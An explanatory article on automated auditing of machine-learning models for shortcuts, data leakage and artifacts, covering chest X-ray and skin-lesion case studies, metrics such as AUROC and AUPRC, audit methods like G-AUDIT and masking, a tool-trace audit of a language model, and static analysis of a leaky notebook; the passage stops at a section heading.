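# Automated auditing of machine-learning models for shortcuts, data leakage and hidden artifacts

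## What are shortcuts, leakage and artifacts, and why can a good test score hide them?

Automated auditing of machine-learning models uses programs to check whether a trained model bases its predictions on sound evidence. The program, called the auditor, may be a fixed statistical test, a tool that analyses code, a single language model or a group of them. Audits are needed because the usual check is weak. Developers train the model on part of their data and report how well it predicts the rest, called the test set. A high score shows that the model can predict labels in data similar to its training data, but not what it bases those predictions on. Sometimes it relies on a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray, or on a drug that a doctor prescribed only after making the diagnosis.

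### Shortcuts, spurious features and artifacts

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the available data but fails where the accidental pattern it relies on is absent. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reaches this definition by classifying decision rules by how widely they generalize. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting, and an ordinary test set detects it. Shortcuts work on both the training data and the ordinary test set, and fail only on data that differ systematically from these, where the intended rule still works.

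Their toy example trains a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved to other positions, because it had been using location. At least three rules give the right answers on the original test (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), so a score on that test cannot show which one the network uses.

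Location is a spurious feature here, meaning an input property that correlates with the label in the data but is not a sound basis for predicting it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, formalises this distinction. Someone first decides which set of input features is relevant to the task. Any correlation in the dataset between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut arises only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The choice of relevant features depends on the aim. For example, background water in a bird photograph is spurious if the aim is to recognise waterbirds by their build, but relevant if the aim is to classify birds by habitat.

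Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water. Others come from how people assembled the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. The signature is an artifact, a trace of data collection or processing that a model can use as a spurious feature. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) gives patient positioning and text annotations as typical artifacts in medical imaging.

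Models pick up such features because ordinary training only lowers the error on labelled examples, and any feature that helps do this can be learned. The Darmstadt survey notes that a model is more likely to learn a shortcut when it is simpler to learn than the relevant features, or when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

### Two hospitals, worked through

Suppose hospital A supplies 500 chest X-rays, 450 of them from ill patients, and hospital B supplies another 500, with 50 from ill patients. Each hospital's equipment leaves a recognisable mark on the image. A rule that labels every image from A as ill and every image from B as healthy is right about 900 of the 1,000 images: the 450 ill patients at A and the 450 healthy patients at B. A random test split of 200 images has on average the same mix, so the rule scores about 90% there too, although it uses no medical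 information.

Repeating the split does not help. Every random division of the same 1,000 images gives roughly the same 90%, and this consistency looks reassuring. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) explain in *Model validation in machine learning* that repetition reduces the chance variation around an estimate, but the estimate may still measure the wrong thing. Developers have to hold out the same kind of unit that will be new when the model is used, whether that is a record, a patient or a whole centre.

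At a third hospital, C, no image carries A's mark, so the rule labels every patient healthy and misses all the ill ones. (If C's equipment happened to resemble A's, the rule would label every patient ill, which is no more useful.) But if only one in ten of C's patients is ill, labeling them all healthy is still 90% accurate. Accuracy alone would not reveal the failure even on C's data, which is one reason researchers report other measures.

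### What the usual measures capture

Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of ill patients whom the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. The rule "from A means ill" has precision and recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 on the pooled data. Its recall falls to zero at hospital C, which exposes the problem, but only to someone who has data from C.

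Most models output a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Two common measures summarise performance across all thresholds. The first, AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to rank healthy patients above ill ones.

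In the two-hospital data, the hospital rule ranks a pair correctly when the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two patients come from the same hospital, and so tie, with probability 0.18. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within either hospital, all images tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Scoring each hospital separately would therefore reveal the shortcut, provided that someone had recorded the hospital and thought to split the results by it.

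AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends strongly on how rare positive cases are. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, so 0.3 is poor when half the patients are ill but very good when 1% are. For example, suppose a model with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 is used on 1,000 patients. If 500 are ill, it flags 450 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, so its precision is 0.9. If 10 are ill, it flags 9 ill patients and 99 healthy ones, so its precision is about 0.08. The AUROC can be the same in both settings.

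Specialists disagree about which measure suits rare conditions. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, prefers AUPRC because a large majority of healthy cases can make AUROC misleadingly high. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects that reasoning, arguing that AUPRC is lower because it measures something else, and that it lacks a clear interpretation. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) adds that AUROC keeps the same probabilistic meaning at any imbalance, and that whether a measure should depend on prevalence varies with the context. The dispute matters for choosing between models but matters little for finding shortcuts, since the hospital rule also reaches an AUPRC of about 0.86 on the pooled data, against 0.5 for guessing.

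### The early X-ray cases

The two-hospital example simplifies a real study. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data. The researchers attributed the gap to sicker patients and looser labelling at Mount Sinai. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

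A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right were strong clues, but in the NIH images that the team examined, most regions were enough on their own to identify the source.

In the study's most telling experiment, the team built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of the images from each source showed pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUROC rose to 0.899, but the model did worse on the Indiana images, at 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its figures are imprecise. The network trained on the natural mix of both sources also scored higher on the Indiana images than networks trained on either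 source alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, so it had probably learned something about the disease along with the shortcut.

In 2020, several research groups building COVID-19 detectors took all their positive images from one collection, which volunteers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and all their negatives from another. Any difference between the collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from elsewhere. When the team swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and they changed more than when the team swapped random patches of the same size.

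Gathering both classes from a single region of Spain did not solve the problem. Testing at another hospital is not always enough either, because some cues also work there. Networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals too, so if more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could rely on sex and still pass the test.

Newer and larger models have the same weakness. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on data in which three quarters of the ill patients had a chest drain, a tube inserted to treat the condition, and three quarters of the healthy ones had none. The test AUROC was 0.995 on ill patients with drains and healthy patients without them, but 0.226, far worse than guessing, on ill patients without drains and healthy patients with them. Adjusting the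 scores separately for patients with and without drains brought both figures to 0.73, which means that the network had also learned real signs of disease but the drain had outweighed them. Classifiers on top of large pretrained image models did better overall but still gave too much weight to the drain.

### How leakage inflates a score

Data leakage is information reaching model development or model inputs that would not be available in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types. Most of what auditors look for falls under four headings:

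- Duplicates, or the same person on both sides of the split: tissue images from one patient sit in both the training and the test set, and the researchers then claim success on new patients.
- Preprocessing on all the data: a team multiplies its rare cases before splitting, so that copies of training cases land in the test set.
- Selection on the test set: a team tries twenty models and reports the test score of the best one.
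- Prediction-time leakage, through an input whose value somebody records only after the moment of prediction: a model "predicts" high blood pressure from a list of drugs that includes blood-pressure medication.

The damage varies a great deal by kind, from almost nothing for most preprocessing to about 0.04 of AUROC for choosing among models by test score, in measurements on 2,047 datasets by Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*

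Leakage overlaps with the terms above, and authors define it differently. Kapoor and Narayanan count as leakage any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collect, sample or preprocess data. They therefore include the pneumonia study, under sampling bias. Under the narrower definition, a hospital's mark is not leakage, because the model can still read the mark in real use and only its link with the disease breaks. Duplicates are leakage even if every image is sound, because the fault lies entirely in the split. The blood-pressure drug is both leakage and a shortcut, since the information arrives too late and is also a poor basis for a diagnosis.

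The distinctions matter because the faults leave evidence in different places. An auditor can find duplicates by comparing records and faulty preprocessing by reading the code. To detect the leak through the drug list, it has to know when each value entered the patient's file. These checks would all miss a scanner mark, which the auditor can find only by examining the images or the model's behaviour.

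Leakage is common in published research. By 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan had found 22 reviews, covering 17 scientific fields, that together identified 294 affected papers. They call this count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined only the text of papers and not the code. Their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields when it was updated in May 2024. Roth still cited that figure in May 2026.

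The count cannot be used as a rate, however, because it adds up whatever reviews the two researchers came across. One review of legal prediction found faults in 156 of 171 papers, accounting for almost a quarter of the total, while a medical review found them in 3 of 15. A paper on the list may also have reached a correct conclusion despite its faulty methods. Kapoor and Narayanan checked what remained after correcting the errors in one field, civil war prediction. Several papers there had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but that advantage disappeared once the leakage was removed.

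### Does the data offer a shortcut, does the model use it, and does that do harm?

These questions are separate and need different evidence. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) worked through all of them in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, a study of skin-cancer images. They used a public collection in which coloured calibration patches appear in 46% of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. These counts are enough to show that a model could use the patches as a shortcut to recognise benign images.

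To test whether a classifier uses the patches, the team painted artificial skin over them in benign test images and compared the predictions before and after. They found that a standard classifier partly relied on the patches. To gauge the harm, they pasted patches into images of malignant lesions, and the classifier then mistook significantly more cancers for benign lesions. This could happen in a clinic whenever someone photographs an undiagnosed lesion with a patch beside it.

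Finding a shortcut in a dataset does not show how a given model uses it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compares image collections and reports that differences in sharpness and contrast separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. Two models can also differ on the same images. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier built on the medical image-and-text model MedCLIP detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.840 in patients with drains and 0.812 in those without. An earlier network trained on the same NIH collection had scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. The smaller gap may mean that the MedCLIP classifier relies less on drains, but some of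 the drain labels were wrong. Of five images that the team inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

The harm a shortcut causes depends on where the model is used. A pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains could perform well at many hospitals, because doctors everywhere treat the condition with drains. Zech and colleagues point to the emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung arrive before treatment and so have no drain. The same model could classify these patients as healthy, and they could be sent home.

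## How do statistical tests show that data offer a shortcut and that a model uses it?

A dataset offers a shortcut when some attribute of the examples, such as the hospital or the camera, helps predict the label and a model can recover that attribute from the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a procedure built around these two conditions that screens data before anyone trains a diagnostic model on them. For each example, it needs the input X, the label Y and a recorded attribute A.

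### How G-AUDIT scores an attribute

G-AUDIT calls the link between attribute and label the attribute's utility, and measures it as mutual information:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, meaning how uncertain someone is about it before learning anything else. H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once they know the attribute. In the example of hospitals A and B, half of the 1,000 patients are ill, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing the hospital makes the odds nine to one and leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The hospital's utility is the difference, about 0.53. G-AUDIT also adjusts this figure for the variables' entropy and for chance, so that an unrelated attribute scores about 0 and one that fully determines the label scores 1.

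A model can use a high-utility attribute as a shortcut only if it can infer the attribute from its input, and an image classifier usually receives the image but not the hospital's name. G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate network to predict the attribute from the input. It uses k-fold cross-validation, so each example's prediction, Â, comes from a network that did not train on that example. Detectability is the mutual information between the true attribute and this prediction, MI(A;Â).

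An attribute is a risk only if both scores are high. If a clinic sees its urgent cases on Mondays, the weekday predicts illness, but it cannot be read from an X-ray. A patient's sex is easy to read from an X-ray, but it is useless as a shortcut if men and women are ill equally often. Even two high scores do not prove a fault, since a real symptom of the disease would also score high on both. Someone who knows the field has to decide which top-ranked attributes are sound evidence.

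### Separating the attribute from the disease

Detectability is harder to measure than it seems, because a network can seem to detect an attribute when it detects only the disease. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, which describes an earlier version of the method. They assigned a made-up tag to some skin-lesion images, more often to malignant ones, without changing the images themselves. Networks trained to predict the tag did well above chance, because they could detect malignancy and use it to predict the tag. This apparent ability to detect the tag disappeared once they controlled for the diagnosis.

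G-AUDIT makes this correction by training a separate attribute predictor for each label, such as one on malignant lesions and another on benign ones. The correction is valid when the disease shapes the input, as it does in an image, but misleading when the input helps determine the label. Suppose the label is death in hospital, and trauma and disease are unrelated among patients as a whole. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, so a comparison within that group would create a link between trauma and disease. In such cases G-AUDIT trains one predictor on all the patients, and where the direction of causation is unclear, it can calculate detectability both ways.

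Pavlak and colleagues checked the method's sensitivity by planting artifacts in 36 combinations of artifact and strength of association. The test correctly classified the artifact as visible in 32 of them. The four misses all involved very light image compression, which barely changed the performance of models trained on those images. The test also detected noise too faint for people to see. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses when the team reversed their link with the diagnosis, which supports using both scores.

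### Results on images, clinical notes and patient tables

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, with the task of separating malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
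| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes at the top describe the picture, not the patient. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions before the test, yet the networks could still recover the original height and width, probably because these are associated with a particular camera or clinic. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a case much like that of the two hospitals, in which a clinic for people at high risk of skin cancer and a general skin clinic use different cameras. Detectability alone does not make an attribute a shortcut. The networks could recover skin colour fairly well, but it carried no information about malignancy in this collection.

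In the two-hospital example, even a utility of 0.05 would correspond to about 63% of patients being ill at one hospital and 37% at the other. To estimate the harm a given utility could cause, G-AUDIT adds an artificial mark that any network can detect, such as a watermark, and sets how closely it follows the label. It then trains a diagnostic model on the marked data and tests it on images where the mark always goes with the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched those found in the skin images, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to an upper limit, since few clinics would have the link reversed in every image.

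The text data were 5,201 passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins, in which a model has to judge whether a doctor's wording stigmatises the patient. In two of the task's three versions, one on patients' compliance and one on their appearance or demeanour, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relies on specialty is not necessarily fair to all groups, because in these records all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black.

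The third dataset was a table of 34,386 intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict death. High detectability is expected for many attributes because they are themselves inputs. Many of the most detectable attributes recorded that a value was missing, such as a temperature that nobody had entered. This is more useful to know, because whether staff order a test can depend on the hospital's routine as well as on the patient. Ventilator use and drugs such as norepinephrine were also highly detectable, but they are harder to judge because they reflect both how ill the patient is and what the staff decided to do. The estimated worst-case loss again reached 0.2 for some attributes.

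G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone has recorded, and a high rank shows what a model could exploit, not what it does exploit.

### Changing how much a model encodes

An image classifier turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image, and then computes its prediction from that list. If a simple classifier can predict a patient's age from the embedding, the model encodes age, but it might not use age in its diagnosis.

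Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, separated encoding from use by varying how strongly networks encoded age and measuring how their errors changed. The networks detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. In each network, a shared part produced the embedding, which fed one output for effusion and another for age. During training, the errors of the age output also adjusted the shared part, and the team multiplied this adjustment by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushed the network to encode age, a negative one pushed it to discard age, and zero gave an ordinary effusion detector. The researchers trained 125 networks, five for each of 25 factors.

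For every network, they then measured how accurately a new predictor could recover age from the embedding, and how much the true-positive and false-positive rates varied with patients' age. If networks that encode age more strongly are systematically less fair, age is acting as a shortcut. In the original data, where patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without it, the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness was weak, at 0.22. Removing some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it widened the age gap to 11 years and raised the correlation to 0.67. In a balanced version of the data, the correlation was no longer significant.

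Measuring encoding alone would not have revealed this. Among networks from which the predictor recovered age to within about nine years, the performance gap per decade of patient age was 1.6% for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the widened data.

The method can also provide evidence that a suspected shortcut is not the main cause of a model's unfairness. In a dermatology model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied by up to 53% per decade. These findings suggested a shortcut, but changing the encoding of age had no significant effect on the unfairness (p = 0.07). Something else was probably the main cause, although a p-value this close to the usual threshold does not rule out a weak shortcut.

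Shortcut testing takes a lot of computation because it requires training many versions of the model. It suits developers who control the training, but a hospital cannot use it to audit a finished model it has bought.

### Thirteen tests on embeddings

An auditor who has only the embeddings can test them directly. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 detection methods in one software package and compares 13 that need no access to the model's inner workings. The package tests whether I(E;A|Y) > 0, meaning that the embedding E contains information about the attribute A beyond what the label Y explains. This resembles detectability in G-AUDIT, but the tests use a trained model's summary of the image instead of the image itself.

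A linear probe tests whether the attribute can be predicted from a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Clustering methods look for groups of similar embeddings. Statistical tests compare each number in the embedding between groups, such as men and women, and fairness measures compare predictions between groups. ShortKit-ML counts how many of the 13 methods flag a possible shortcut.

The team first tried 12 of the methods on artificial embeddings with a planted difference between two groups. Five methods flagged the difference when it was 0.2 standard deviations on the planted dimensions, and eight did at 0.8 or above. The other four never flagged it because they depend on training behaviour or predictions, which artificial embeddings lack.

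A more serious problem was that three methods flagged data with no difference at all every time. These three were among the five that had flagged the weakest planted difference. Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms, but it also meant missing the weakest difference.

The same three methods inflate the results on real X-rays. Across seven image models tested on CheXpert, a large public X-ray collection, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged sex, and six or seven flagged age and race. Without the three unreliable methods, the counts fall to three to five out of ten for sex, and three or four for age and race. These counts are still generous because they include a frequency-based method that flagged every CheXpert case, but also flagged all the null data when embeddings had 512 numbers, and real embeddings are often longer. Without that method too, the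 counts are two to four out of nine for sex, and two or three for age and race.

Agreement between methods can also be uninformative. Within every model, the same methods flagged both age and race. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to the yes-or-no thresholds, not to any similarity in how the models encode the two attributes.

The linear probe detected sex in most of the models but never race, and the team suggests that the models encode race in a more complex, non-linear way. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this explanation. That study had far more images, and its linear probes distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUROC of 0.83 on MIMIC-CXR, one of the two X-ray collections in the ShortKit-ML study. ShortKit-ML's tests for race on that collection used about 1,270 images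 and compared White patients with everyone else, so the small sample, the coarser grouping or the threshold may explain why its probe did not detect race.

### Removing an attribute to see whether predictions suffer

Cajas and colleagues warn that a flag does not establish that a model relies on the attribute. Kim and colleagues tested reliance by removing the attribute from the embedding. They fitted a linear model that predicts each number in the embedding from the attribute, subtracted the predicted part, and retrained a simple classifier on what was left. The fall in AUROC measures how much the classifier depended on the attribute. They did this for 24 patient attributes, ten X-ray findings and six image models.

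How strongly the model encoded an attribute was a poor predictor of how much it depended on that attribute. The probes recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the accuracy of the findings by less than 0.001. Removing race lowered accuracy by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recover, with an AUROC of 0.774, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 0.018, the most of any attribute. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding in the patient records explained about half of the variation in dependence. That association is close to what G-AUDIT measures as utility, so the result supports checking utility before worrying about everything a model encodes.

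Dependence on heart failure is not necessarily a fault, because the condition can cause some of the findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The procedure removes only information that a linear model can capture, and a small neural network could still recover sex and race from the cleaned embeddings with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. When the team repeated the removal with a non-linear method for five attributes, sex and race again mattered least, although their effect was not quite zero.

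A model that depends little on race can still perform unequally across racial groups. The gap in AUROC between groups averaged 0.069, at least 30 times the loss from removing race. As with Brown and colleagues' acne model, the unequal performance had some cause other than direct use of the attribute.

### Hiding the part of the image that matters

The methods so far need a named attribute, but masking needs only a map of where the medical evidence should be. If a model still detects lung disease in images with the lungs blacked out, it must be using something else.

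Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. They made five versions of each image: the full image, one with the lungs blacked out along their outline, one with the whole rectangle containing the lungs blacked out, one showing only the outlined lungs, and one showing only the rectangle. They trained a separate network on each version and tested every network on all five.

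Networks trained and tested on images with the rectangle blacked out still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the borders of the images must contain further clues. These results show that the data offer shortcuts. Evidence that models use them comes from the networks trained on full images. For all five conditions tested, these networks did better when the area inside the lung outlines was hidden than when only that area was visible. The unfamiliar black surroundings in the lungs-only images may account for part of that difference, but they cannot explain why the networks did so well without the lungs.

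Some medically relevant signs remain visible, such as an enlarged heart between the blacked-out lungs or effusion that extends beyond their outline. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the images. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in images with the lungs hidden, both in images where only the area inside the lungs' outline was blacked out. The networks were evidently using information that a trained reader did not.

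By contrast, the results on eye photographs looked like those of a model that has learned the right thing. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and particularly from the size of the pale cup inside it relative to the whole disc. On Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 images, networks scored 0.68 on full images and 0.78 on images showing only the disc. The score fell to 0.58 with the disc hidden and to 0.44 with a rectangle around it hidden.

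A further test showed how a shortcut could lie inside the relevant region. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so the size of the visible patch should not matter. But when the team slightly enlarged the patch in only one class of images, the disc-only network separated the two classes perfectly, apparently because it had learned to use size. The test altered the mask and not the eye, so it does not prove that a network trained on full photographs does the same. Hiding the disc removes both the legitimate evidence and the shortcut, so the score falls whichever one the network uses. Finding such a shortcut requires changing the suspected feature while leaving everything else in place, which some agents now do by generating and editing test images.

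### Why heat maps miss unknown shortcuts

Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, have the same limitation. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, a method that covers patches of the image in many combinations and calculates each patch's share of the change in output. On some chest X-rays it highlighted a pacemaker as evidence for an enlarged heart, which a doctor can recognise as a shortcut. In the eye photographs it highlighted the optic disc, among other areas, but it could not show whether the network compared the cup with the disc or only measured the disc. Heat maps also do not readily reveal a cue spread over the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

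In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well such explanations work when nobody knows what to look for. They added one of three spurious signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The images were photographs of dogs and X-rays of hands and knees.

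They first confirmed that each model had learned the flaw, using what they call a spurious score. For a signal c linked to class j, it is

P( model predicts j after adding c | model did not predict j before )

This measure is the share of images from other predicted classes that switch to class j once the signal is present. The team counted models above 0.85 as relying on the signal, and models below 0.1 for every signal and class as normal. They then compared the explanations from the two groups. Besides heat maps, they tested concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

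Heat maps and concept activation could confirm that a model relied on a visible signal, such as the tag, if the user already suspected that signal and supplied images containing it. They worked less well for the blur. An unsuspecting user would have only ordinary images without the signal, and on those images none of the methods reliably distinguished the faulty models from the normal ones. Heat maps also gave false positives, marking the signal as important to models that did not rely on it.

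In one experiment, 200 people saw predictions from a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations, and rated whether they would recommend using it. About half had trained a model before. Among participants who were not warned about possible spurious signals, no type of explanation helped to expose the faulty models. Among those who were warned, only concept activation helped, and only for visible signals.

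*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious features. But both papers compare models that have a shortcut with models that do not, and someone auditing a real model seldom has a version without the shortcut to compare it with.

### Finding the text that gives the answer away

Shortcuts can also enter through the tools that a language model consults. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage audit that first looks for a shortcut in each tool's output, then removes it to see whether the model depended on it. In the paper's immunology example, a model has to predict whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on the surface of an immune cell, will bind to a given peptide, a short protein fragment. The model receives the sequences, along with reports from five analysis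 tools.

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on this task and tested it on 4,898 examples with peptides absent from the training data. It reached an AUROC of 0.8136, while a version without the tool reports scored 0.4928, no better than guessing. This gap appeared to show that the model had learned to interpret the biological evidence.

In the first stage, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the text of the reports. It counts short strings of words or characters, gives more weight to strings that are rare across the dataset, and combines them by logistic regression. It uses no knowledge of biology, so any success on the test examples points to a pattern in the text. On all five reports together it scored 0.4876, which would have suggested that the text offered no shortcut. When the researchers ran it on each report separately, it scored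 0.6365 on the third, which came from a tool that predicts how mutations affect a protein's stability.

The third report included the name of its source file, which ended in an identification number for the protein structure. Numbers beginning with 21 tended to belong to pairs that bind, and numbers beginning with 17 to pairs that do not. A lookup table using only the first two digits scored 0.6967.

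The classifier missed this pattern in the combined text because the other reports diluted it. As the team added them one by one to the third report, the score fell from 0.6365 to 0.6049, 0.5284, 0.4956 and 0.4876. Adding text unrelated to the label had a similar effect. Finding no shortcut in a long combined text is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The second stage tests whether the language model used the identification numbers. Without retraining the model, the researchers replaced every identification number in the prompts with a placeholder. In separate tests, they replaced the peptide sequences, as a control, and the headings, tags and field names.

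| Text replaced | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8136 |
| Identification numbers | 0.4972 |
| Peptide sequences | 0.8152 |
| Headings, tags and field names | 0.5189 |

Without the numbers, the model did no better than guessing, even though all the biological measurements were still there. The control shows that replacing text does not in itself harm the model, since the team replaced more peptides than numbers. It also adds to the doubt that the model learned biology, because predicting binding should require information about the peptide.

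The last row of the table shows that replacing headings and field names was almost as damaging, even though they contain no information about a particular receptor. The model was evidently sensitive to the layout of the prompt, so a large drop after a replacement does not by itself prove that the missing text was a shortcut. The case against the identification numbers is stronger because the first stage had independently shown that they predict the label. Swapping the numbers between examples, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers on X-rays, would be a cleaner test because it would leave the layout intact.

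## How do programs find data leakage in code, pipelines and published results?

The tests described so far examine a dataset or a trained model, but many leaks arise in the code that splits the data, prepares it and computes the score. Static analysis tools look for these leaks without running the code. They track each dataset through the code and warn if information from the test data is used to fit the model or a preprocessing step such as scaling.

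### A leak in five lines

Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents that hold Python code in short blocks called cells. This example shortens a loan-approval notebook from *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, 2025):

```
X, y = load_data()
X_scaled = MinMaxScaler().fit_transform(X)
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_scaled, y)
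model = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
accuracy = model.score(X_test, y_test)
```

Line 2 rescales every column so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. It takes those two values from the whole table, including the rows that line 3 later moves to the test set. Suppose a column holds 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the last two rows become test data. The training value 20 becomes 0.33. If the last value were 110 instead, 20 would become 0.1, so the test data have influenced the training data.

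Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, catch this by classifying operations according to how they treat rows. Replacing blanks with a fixed value handles each row separately and leaks nothing. Computing a mean or a range combines many rows, so the result carries information about all of them. The team calls these "map" and "reduce" operations, and went through the documentation of popular libraries to label the functions by hand. Applied to the example, the analysis runs as follows:

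1. Line 2 fits the scaler on `X`, which is a reduce operation. `X_scaled` therefore carries information from every row of `X`.
2. Line 3 derives `X_train` and `X_test` from `X_scaled`.
3. The call to `fit` in line 4 identifies `X_train` as the model's training data, and the call to `score` in line 5 identifies `X_test` as its test data.
4. Tracing both back, the tool finds that the training data contain reduced information from `X`, and that the test data also come from `X`. This combination matches its rule for preprocessing leakage.

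The fix is to split the data first, fit the scaler on the training rows, and apply it to both sets. The reduce operation then uses only the training rows, so the alarm disappears.

The tool also has rules for overlap leakage and multi-test leakage. In overlap leakage, training and test data share rows, for example because someone typed the wrong variable name or oversampled rare cases before splitting the data. In multi-test leakage, the notebook repeatedly evaluates models on the same data and keeps no untouched data for a final test. The code does not show whether a dataset was meant for choosing models or for the final test, so the tool treats any data used for more than one evaluation as data for choosing models.

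### How accurate the analysers are

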